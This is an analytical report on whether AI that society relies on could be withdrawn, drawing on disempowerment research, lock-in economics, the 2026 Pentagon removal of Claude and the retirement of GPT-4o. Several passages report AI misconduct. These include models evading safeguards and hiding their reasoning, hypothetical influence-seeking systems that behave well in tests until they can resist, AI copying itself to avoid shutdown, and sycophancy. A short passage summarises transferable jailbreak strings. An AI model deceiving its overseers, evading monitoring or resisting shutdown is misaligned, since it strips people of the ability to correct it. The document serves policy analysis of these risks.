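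Pressure to cut costs is likely to be a constant threat to the fallback. In one of Shelby's examples, a company introduces an AI assistant for customer service and keeps a call centre that could take over. Managers may gradually shrink the call centre until it no longer could. A company that keeps its call centre large enough has higher costs than competitors that don't, and it may see no benefit for years.

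As evidence of the AI's safety accumulates, operators are more tempted to let the fallback lapse, and sometimes they should. In the example above, the fallback was worth 8 when the chance of a defect was 20%. At 2% it is worth only 0.8, so paying 5 for it would be a waste even if the operator bore the whole loss. But if staying with a defective system would cause a loss of 400 instead of 40, the fallback is worth 8 again. Strong evidence of safety can therefore replace a fallback up to a point, and a good fallback can make up for weaker evidence. This suggests a compromise in which an operator must show that its AI meets a higher safety standard before letting its fallback lapse.

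Different suppliers may also share a defect, because they train their models on similar data with similar methods and may rent computers from the same cloud company. If half the serious defects in one model also occur in its replacement, switching will fix the problem only half the time. An earlier version from the same supplier could be an even worse choice. In the scenario where a model hijacks other users' requests, the developer refuses to bring back its older models until it knows whether they would do the same. A fallback without AI avoids this problem, which is a reason to keep one for the most critical work even though it costs more. Perez also wants fallbacks that don't depend on AI, in case an attempt to stop a system fails.

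Even a well-funded organisation may have no earlier practice to preserve. The hospital group could have kept its night rounds, which existed before the sepsis tool. But if AI agents have written a hospital's software and nobody on the staff has ever understood it, the hospital has no earlier way of maintaining it to go back to. It could keep a simpler system that its own programmers understand, or hire people to learn the new one. If it does neither, the AI is hard to withdraw from the first day, and the hospital's main protection is the quality of the AI.

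## The case for holding back wide reliance until alignment is far more mature

A hospital that cannot maintain its own software can still hire programmers from another company, or send patients to a hospital that never adopted the AI. But suppose fifty hospital groups depend on the same sepsis tool, and each would need 100 nurses who can spot sepsis unaided to do without it. If one group gives up the tool, it can look for those nurses in the rest of the health service, but if all fifty give it up in the same month, they need 5,000 nurses and there may be nowhere left to recruit them.

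People who want to hold back wide reliance on AI think that society as a whole could become unable to withdraw it. One organisation can withdraw its AI because others can help it through the transition. If governments, companies and the regulators who would organise a withdrawal all relied on AI, withdrawing it step by step might no longer be possible. On this view, alignment would have to mature before society relied on AI widely.

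### Goals that are easy to measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early account of how this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because nobody can quickly tell whether the help worked. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for reaching any goal that people can measure quickly. A police force might use it to reduce complaints, and end up hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining.

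At first people would notice such problems and improve the measures. Christiano fears that society would eventually become too complicated for unaided humans to do this, so people would automate the corrections too, again with targets that are easy to measure. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, especially since people would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. If it grew by 2% a year and a rival that started at the same size grew by 6%, the rival's economy would be more than twice as big after twenty years.

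Christiano also worries that training could produce AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training to gain influence, and it would have reason to look trustworthy in tests. It might behave well until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or serious cyberattack could then set off a cascade of failures. Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without a large and possibly very expensive effort to reduce their dependence on automated systems.

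Christiano's view challenges OpenAI's hope of learning from small mistakes. He thinks people may not respond adequately until they get a clear warning, and that if they are good at fixing small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one.

Christiano presents all this as what happens if developers fail to solve "intent alignment" (roughly, getting AI to try to do what its operators want). His argument therefore supports putting alignment first, but he describes possible mechanisms without showing how likely they are, and he says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. OpenAI's long-running model got around its safeguards, but it did so to complete its tasks, which is weaker evidence than a system trying to gain influence for its own sake would be.

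### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. It first asks why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need people's labour and cooperation to function, which the paper suggests may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

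In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI did the work, most people would no longer earn that money. They might still live well on investments or government payments while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, people would struggle to afford necessities because AI companies would outbid them for land and energy.

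Rising wages would not be a reliable sign that people were safe. Kulveit and his colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages grow as automation spreads, then collapse before AI can do every task.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need has encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated surveillance and weapons would depend on its citizens much less. The closest existing examples are "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a strong democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Institutions that people build while they have leverage may therefore survive after they lose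 it.

Elections could continue through all this. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical democracy in which nobody censors criticism of policy, but the policies have become too technically opaque for citizens to contest.

Culture has depended on people to spread it. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed, which limited the harm it could do. AI that writes, recommends and discusses ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and his colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then adopt the persona after a few lines of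 prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could reproduce it so easily.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

If companies stop needing workers, a government could tax the companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and his colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. The government would gain power over its citizens while having less reason to serve them.

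Attempts to protect culture or the state face similar problems. A government could restrict manipulative AI content, but that would give officials more power over what people read and believe. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help only if AI had not already distorted voters' beliefs. Companies would also have the money and good reasons to influence both voters and officials, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

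Shifting a burden does not always make an institution fail. Retired people in many democracies live largely on public pensions, pay less tax than they once did and still have considerable political influence. But they live among working people who expect to need the same pensions one day. It is much less clear what would happen if nearly everyone depended on the state in this way.

People might also give up control without deciding to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no agreed goals, so it could lose control through many separate decisions to delegate, each of them reasonable. A hospital manager who automates the night rota decides for only one hospital, and nobody is responsible for the combined effect of such decisions.

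Kulveit and his colleagues think that society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did what its user asked, so aligning individual systems would not be enough. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems responsive to human values, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for this. This creates a problem for people who want to wait for alignment, because the wait could be very long if readiness required such a plan.

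They want human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and better ways to measure human influence, but they do not themselves propose a general halt. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason companies and countries have to get around it.

### Why people might not be able to pull the plug

At least six things could stop people from switching AI off, and any one of them might be enough.

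| Obstacle | Why it makes switching off difficult | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The system becomes powerful before people can react | Caution in advance and faster shutdown procedures |
| Hidden danger | People do not recognise the harm until late | Better tools for examining how models work |
| Robustness | The system has no single point of failure | No clear remedy |
| Dependence | Switching off harms people who rely on the system, so they resist | Fallbacks, and less reliance on unproven AI |
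| Defence | The system has weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection on its side | Stronger computer security, and keeping AI away from weapons |
| Expansion | The system copies itself or spreads faster than people can remove it | Controls on computing power |

Dependence differs from the other obstacles to withdrawing an AI system because it can arise with simple software that has no ability or tendency to protect itself. It may well be the first obstacle that people meet, and it can be emotional as well as economic. Someone who regards a chatbot as a partner may fight its removal as hard as a company whose business depends on it. But a fallback addresses only this obstacle. A hospital with plenty of nurses practised in working without AI would be no better able to stop an AI system that was copying itself across the internet.

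*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes formal authority to stop an AI system from the practical ability to do it. That ability depends on whether people can observe what the system is doing, find and isolate the parts responsible, get permission in time and keep essential services running.

Backup systems can make AI easier or harder to withdraw. A second way of detecting sepsis makes it easier to switch off the first, but if the backup is a copy of the same faulty model, people have to find and stop that too.

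The distinction applies to whole societies too. A parliament might have the legal right to ban an AI system that manages the electricity grid but be unable to use that right because no engineers remain who can run the grid. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely risk scenarios involve a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. People in that world might not know which systems to ban.

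### What supporters of holding back demand

The best-known demand is for a ban on developing superintelligence, which does not yet exist. In October 2025, AI scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell joined business and religious leaders in calling for the ban (Fortune, 2025). They defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead.

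The first condition is a test of safety maturity. The second concerns public consent, so even a perfectly safe system could fail it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), an announcement by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, cites the institute's own poll, in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The statement does not specify which scientists must agree or how to measure public support.

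*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) describes how governments could enforce such a prohibition. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitored runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Inspectors would track AI chips and monitor any facility with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and the halt might last for decades.

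Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up beneficial AI capabilities, a loss that supporters of holding back have to weigh against the danger. They also say that governments do not yet have the political will for the plan.

Both proposals would hold back more powerful AI without necessarily limiting reliance on AI. Scher and his colleagues would let people keep using existing systems. During a twenty-year halt, fifty hospital groups could rebuild their operations around today's models and then might find them nearly impossible to give up. The halt would give the hospitals more time to discover the models' defects and would reduce the danger from AI clever enough to resist correction, but it would do little to preserve the fallbacks they would need if the models were withdrawn.

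*Say No To Reckless AI*, a 2026 declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, addresses reliance more directly. It repeats the demand about superintelligence and adds that people should decide "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". It also calls for humans to have both the authority and the capacity to override AI, which would require organisations to keep people who can do the work. It does not set a safety level for wider reliance. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge promoted by popular online video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

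### Keeping the strongest models inside the companies

By late 2026, whether to hold AI back had become a practical question for some developers. Drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another option was to keep future frontier models for internal use.

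The sources had two main concerns. Rewarding a model for passing tests can also teach it to cheat, including by getting around safeguards. And the most advanced models increasingly hide or misrepresent their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Employees who spoke anonymously may not be typical of their colleagues, but they know far more than the public about models that outsiders cannot examine.

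Keeping a model internal prevents hospitals and governments from building directly on it. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Unreleased models have caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

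Internal use can also create dependence. A company that relies on its best model to write its code and check its other models may find that model very hard to withdraw. Christiano described a similar risk in 2019, writing that if AI progress were fast enough, the same basic problems could arise within one laboratory instead of across the world. Society could also come to depend on such a model indirectly. Mills reports that some people favour keeping the most capable AI inside the companies and giving outsiders access through products for business and science. Customers might then rely on the results of a model they could not inspect or replace.

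### Resistance and permanence

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds accounts of gradual disempowerment implausible because they tend to assume that people put up little effective resistance. He objects that Kulveit and his colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose work or freedom often organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, so disempowerment would be unlikely to take the same form everywhere.

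If countries differ, some may keep the skills and institutions that others lose, and so preserve the outside help that a society-wide withdrawal would need. But Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking, one of his examples of resistance, was often short-lived. He also expects workers and companies that depend on AI to band together to defend it, which could make withdrawal harder. He thinks societies have often corrected their technological mistakes, but he warns against assuming that they always will, and accepts that people could lose control of AI permanently.

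*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that extensive delegation is not necessarily irreversible, so a claim of permanent loss needs its own explanation. People may still have the right to change the arrangement, other systems to use and institutions that can organise the change. Even if a society failed to recover for many years, that would not prove it never could.

Losing skills probably wouldn't make dependence on AI permanent, since people can relearn what earlier generations knew, though patients might suffer in the meantime. Competition between countries could keep them all dependent for a long time, but an international agreement could in principle end that competition. Automated police and armies might block reform for much longer. The clearest way for a loss of control to become permanent is for AI systems to be powerful enough to resist people's attempts to regain it.

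If only highly capable, autonomous systems can make the loss permanent, the case for waiting is strong for them and much weaker for a sepsis tool. That would favour something closer to the superintelligence statement than to a general limit on reliance. But a temporary loss can also justify caution. In the worked example, being unable to leave for ten periods lowered the highest acceptable chance of a defect from 71% to 20%.

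### Leaded petrol and asbestos

Societies have withdrawn entrenched technologies before. American companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s. Several workers died making the additive in 1924, and public health experts soon warned about the exhaust, but drivers around the world kept using leaded petrol for decades. The US government began forcing down the lead content of petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

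Asbestos has been even harder to remove. A British factory inspector reported its harmful effects in 1898, and Britain banned the last type in common use in 1999. Much of the asbestos is still in older buildings, and diseases caused by past exposure kill about 5,000 people in Britain each year.

These cases are evidence that society can withdraw something it relies on widely. Governments acted one country and one use at a time, against industries with a lot of money to lose. But such a withdrawal can take most of a century, and people can keep dying long afterwards, so the cases offer little reassurance about AI that may cause harm much faster.

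Doctors did not need lead to measure it in children's blood, and officials did not need asbestos to draft a ban. People correcting mistakes with AI might lack this advantage. If doctors, officials and judges all relied on AI in their work, a shared defect could weaken their ability to recognise the harm and respond to it.

Neither withdrawal required people to give up what the material had helped them do. Refiners found other ways to make petrol burn smoothly, so drivers kept their cars, and builders used other kinds of insulation.

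## Replacing one model compared with giving up AI altogether

A hospital group can switch from a faulty sepsis tool to another without hiring more night staff, much as refiners replaced lead in petrol with other additives. But even a group that has changed suppliers three times may not know whether it could manage without AI.

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude models from its systems after building a good deal of work around them. The removal shows that a customer can get rid of even an embedded model if it has other models to turn to. Someone who thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of withdrawing AI could cite this case, but it barely tested whether the Pentagon could work without any AI.

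### Switching costs and increasing returns

Economists have mostly studied replacement. In *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey of the field, Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer explain that a customer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to one supplier that it would have to repeat for another. With an AI model, the investment might be prompts tuned to it, a security approval, or the staff's sense of when to distrust its answers.

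A supplier can overcharge an existing customer by roughly the switching cost before the customer leaves. Rival suppliers know this, so they cut their prices to win new customers. In the simplest case, if it costs c to provide the service and s to switch, suppliers charge c − s in the first period and c + s in the second. The customer pays 2c in total, the same as if switching were free. So lock-in doesn't always make customers poorer, but a low opening price does little to help a customer who later finds that the product is dangerous.

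Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how a whole market can get stuck with one technology. In one of his examples, two technologies, A and B, both improve as more people adopt them, but B improves faster.

| Number of people who have already adopted it | Value of A to the next person | Value of B to the next person |
|---|---|---|
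| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first person picks A, because 10 is more than 4. Everyone after that does the same, since B is still worth only 4. Once a hundred people have adopted A, it is worth 20 to the next person. B would have been worth 34 if they had all chosen it instead, but nobody wants to be the first to switch and get only 4. A subsidy of just over 6 would have persuaded the first person to choose B, but persuading the next person now would take more than 16.

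Arthur was writing about rival technologies, such as two designs of nuclear reactor, but the same thing could happen between AI and unaided work. As more hospitals use AI to detect sepsis, nursing schools have less reason to teach the older method and software companies have less reason to support it, so the next hospital finds that method harder to keep. Competition between AI companies does nothing to stop this. Better and cheaper models make it easier to leave any one supplier, but they also give hospitals more reason to replace unaided work with AI. Giving up AI altogether can therefore get harder even as replacing one model gets easier.

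Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think harmful lock-in is much rarer than Arthur's example suggests. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they disputed the popular story that typists are stuck with the QWERTY keyboard even though August Dvorak's layout is far better. Much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a badly designed US Navy study and from Dvorak himself, who stood to profit. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists who retrained on his layout did no better than those who got extra practice on QWERTY.

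Liebowitz and Margolis made the general argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995). People often sensibly keep an old product because switching would cost more than it is worth. They may also regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a failure only when people missed a better arrangement that they could have identified and reached at the time. They expect such failures to be uncommon, because somebody could usually make money by moving people to the better arrangement, perhaps by paying early users to switch.

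This is a good reason to expect customers to move between AI models fairly easily. A rival can pay for a hospital's switch and earn the money back from the subscription. It is harder to see who would profit from paying the hospital to rebuild its night rounds, particularly if the people at risk are patients who had no part in the sale. Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right that people seldom get stuck through an avoidable mistake, a hospital that chose sensibly still bears the cost of leaving if the tool turns out to be defective.

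### The Pentagon removes Claude

Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified work in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The company announced a $200 million defence contract the following July. The military mainly used Claude to search and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports, according to a source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Claude also worked inside Maven, the software company Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence and selecting targets, but could not fire a weapon itself.

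The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In mid-February an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)).

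On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day. The formal designation followed on 3 March, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, and the Pentagon announced on 5 March that it had notified the company (Fortune, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

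The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. She would consider exemptions only for critical operations with "no viable alternative". Those exemptions could extend past the 180 days, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

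A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. The surrounding work was slower, because engineers had to disconnect Claude from one program at a time, security officials had to approve the substitute, and users had to learn its weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

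In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Parts of Maven relied on prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild some of its software as well as change the model. An official said some staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for tasks they used to do with Claude, such as searching large datasets.

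Some staff delayed the switch because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to commit to another supplier or leave in a way that would let them return quickly. Option value worked against withdrawal here, because people who think an order may be reversed have a reason to postpone anything that would be expensive to redo.

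The deadline also changed. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, but Davies's first memo moved the deadline to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo in April restarted the 180 days and moved it to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force didn't issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. The Air Force's research laboratory wrote to contractors in July, asking them to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them a month later. This was difficult because software companies often build on one another's products, and a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude.

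The removal continued while courts ruled first against the government and then for it. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation against Anthropic, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). But the Pentagon had also designated the company under a second law, and a federal appeals court sided with the government on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

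According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". In October the Pentagon said it no longer used Claude at all, but BBC sources said Claude had still been in Maven only days before. Both accounts could be partly right if Maven's users had switched to a new model while some older workflows still called Claude, but nobody has settled the point publicly.

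### Seven months, with other models waiting

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace its main supplier of classified AI. That was longer than the original six-month limit but much shorter than Saunders's estimate for certification alone. People who depend on a system, or earn money from maintaining it, may overestimate how long it takes to replace. The Pentagon may also have hurried its security reviews, in which case the switch brought extra risk from the new models.

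The Pentagon also had advantages that a hospital group would lack. It could order its staff and contractors to comply, and one official said they were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". It had money and the attention of several of the world's largest AI companies. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, and Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

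Meta and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's largest corporate customers, are now trying something similar for their own reasons. Both are working to reduce their employees' use of Claude (The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*). They have large AI businesses of their own, so they too are unusually well placed to switch.

Users disagree about what the Pentagon lost. Michael said Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster, but he had led the dispute with Anthropic and had a motive to say so. In the spring, a contractor had complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The official also blamed the government platform, which did not let staff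 build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is partly unfair to the new models.

Reliance on AI appears to have deepened meanwhile. At the end of August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official with access to the platform had told his team to run all their work through AI at least once before bringing it to him. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and his remedy was to get several.

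The staff who went back to Excel came closest to giving up AI. Their experience suggests that at least some people could still search data by hand, but it is little evidence that people could take over Claude's largest tasks. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in Iran, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. An officer with a spreadsheet could not keep up that pace. The Pentagon never had to work without AI, but if it had, it would have had to run a slower campaign or hire far more analysts.

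The reason for replacing a model also affects whether it can stay in use until the new one is ready. The Pentagon was replacing Claude because of a dispute over terms, not because it had found a fault in Claude's work. It went on using Claude in the war with Iran after declaring Anthropic a risk to national security, which was tolerable if Claude was working well. But if a hospital group's tool caused ten extra deaths a month, using it during a seven-month replacement would lead to 70 more deaths. The group might have to turn the tool off at once, and would then need a way to work without AI until the new one was ready.

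### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. It controlled both the old model and its replacement, so it didn't have to negotiate with a supplier or search for the old model among contractors. Many users were furious. Some had built routines around GPT-4o, and others missed it like a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring it back for paying customers. He later said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on, and that users seemed more attached to particular models than people had been to earlier technologies.

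OpenAI tried again in late January 2026, announcing that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had given newer models more of the warmth people liked. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

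GPT-4o was harder to remove than its technical role would suggest, because consumers, unlike soldiers and office staff, can cancel their subscriptions and complain in public. OpenAI first tried to remove it in a day, but needed six months, better substitutes and a little over two weeks' notice to do so.

Attachment can also make a model's defect harder to remove. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter users less, and reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in its tests. Some of the warmth that people wanted back may have been the sycophancy that OpenAI was trying to reduce. If users think a safer model is worse because it flatters them less, they could switch to a rival that flatters them more.

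Most of GPT-4o's users were choosing between one AI model and another. For people who had treated it as a companion, losing it was closer to giving up AI altogether, though even they could start again with a different model.

### When the replacement has the same fault

Different suppliers' models tend to share faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that switches from one leading model to another may therefore get many of the same faults, although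 errors on multiple-choice questions are a rough guide to dangerous behaviour in real use.

Some defects come from the way developers train models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants from three companies and found that all of them tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. They traced this partly to human feedback, the stage of training in which people choose between a model's answers. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their views, so training rewarded agreement. A customer who left one of these assistants because it flattered them would have met the same problem in the next. Developers can reduce such a fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but only by changing how they train models, which customers can't do.

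A weakness that several models share can be more serious in some than in others. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used openly available models to find strings of odd text that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings also worked on other companies' models, but they succeeded 66% of the time against Google's PaLM 2 and only 2.1% of the time against Claude 2. Switching from PaLM 2 to Claude 2 would therefore have greatly reduced a user's exposure to this particular attack.

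Sometimes researchers find a fault in every supplier's product at once. In January 2018, *Spectre Attacks*, by Kocher, Horn and colleagues, showed that attackers could steal data by exploiting a standard technique for making computer processors faster. Intel, AMD and ARM had all used the technique for years, so customers could not avoid the problem by changing brands. They kept using computers, installed software patches, accepted that some machines would run more slowly, and waited for new designs.

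Repairing a system in place is therefore a third possibility, and defenders of heavy reliance on AI can reasonably hope for it. But engineers were able to limit the damage quickly because they understood how processors worked. If every leading AI model started deceiving its users and nobody knew why, developers might be unable to repair them.

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have a simple way to account for shared faults, called the beta-factor model. It assumes that some fraction β of a component's failures would strike every similar component together. If each of n models has a probability q of a serious defect, the chance that all of them are defective is roughly

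βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

Suppose q is 10%. If defects are independent, so that β is zero, the chance that every model is defective is 1% with two suppliers and 0.01% with four. If 30% of defects are shared, the chance is 3.5% with two suppliers and 3.0% with four. The extra suppliers make almost no difference in the second case because they cannot reduce the 3% chance of a shared defect. Once an operator has found a serious defect in its current model, the chance that all the others have it too is at least 30%.

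This affects how strict a safety standard should be. In the worked example with ten periods, an operator that could leave a defective system at a cost of 5 should accept a defect probability of up to 69%. Suppose that 5 is the cost of replacement, and that giving up reliance would cost 300. If 30% of defects force the operator to give up reliance, the average cost of leaving is

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 300 = 93.5

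The highest acceptable probability of a defect falls to

100/(100 + 40 + 93.5) = 43%

These figures leave out anything the operator would earn from a replacement, and the 30% is only illustrative. Still, almost all of the average cost comes from cases where replacement fails. A regulator that measured only how easily customers could change supplier would set the standard far too low for this operator.

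### How to measure the cost of giving up reliance

A fair test of giving up AI would have to remove every kind of AI. If a hospital group turns off its sepsis tool but nurses can ask a chatbot the same question, the trial measures how well they replace one AI with another. The group would also have to find the AI in its laboratory, rostering and medical records software, the kind of search that the Pentagon's contractors struggled with.

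The group could randomly divide similar wards into three sets. One would keep the usual tool, another would switch to a rival's, and the third would work without AI. The usual tool could still run silently on the wards without AI, as in a rehearsed switch-off, while a doctor elsewhere watched its alerts and stepped in when nurses missed a case. The group would count each intervention as a miss.

Suppose the wards with the usual tool catch 90% of sepsis cases in time, those with a rival's tool catch 88%, and those without AI catch 75%, even with two extra nurses each. Replacing the tool then lowers the detection rate by two percentage points, while giving up AI lowers it by 15 points and adds the nurses' wages. A single night would not be enough to establish this, because the first week might be much worse than the fourth, or staff might cope well at first and then tire. The trial should therefore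 continue until the results settle. The total loss is the shortfall added up over that period, plus the money spent on the transition.

Even a well-run trial would underestimate how difficult a wider withdrawal would be, because the wards without AI could borrow nurses from the others. A regulator would have to add up the extra nurses every hospital group would need at once and compare the total with the number available. It would also need to check whether the groups' suppliers, laboratories and ambulance services could work without AI at the same time.

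Other organisations could adapt the method. The Pentagon could give two teams of analysts the same set of old intelligence reports, let one team use AI, and compare how long each took and what each missed. A record of how Pentagon staff managed with Excel in the spring of 2026 would be a useful start. The results would need updating, because they depend on how many participants had ever done the work without AI.

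## Whether people keep the skills to work without AI

A hospital group can keep all its night nurses and still have no fallback if its AI tool for spotting sepsis is withdrawn. A nurse who made the night rounds for ten years may get worse at spotting sepsis once the tool does it for her, and a nurse who joined after the tool arrived may never have learned how. A few refresher shifts might be enough for the experienced nurse, but the newer one would need full training from somebody who still knows how to do the work. Researchers have looked for lost skill mainly among doctors who examine the bowel, and for failure to learn mainly among students and programmers.

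### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark likely growths on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those in the three months after, leaving out a period when the doctors were getting used to it. The study covered 1,443 examinations without AI, done by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their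 unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

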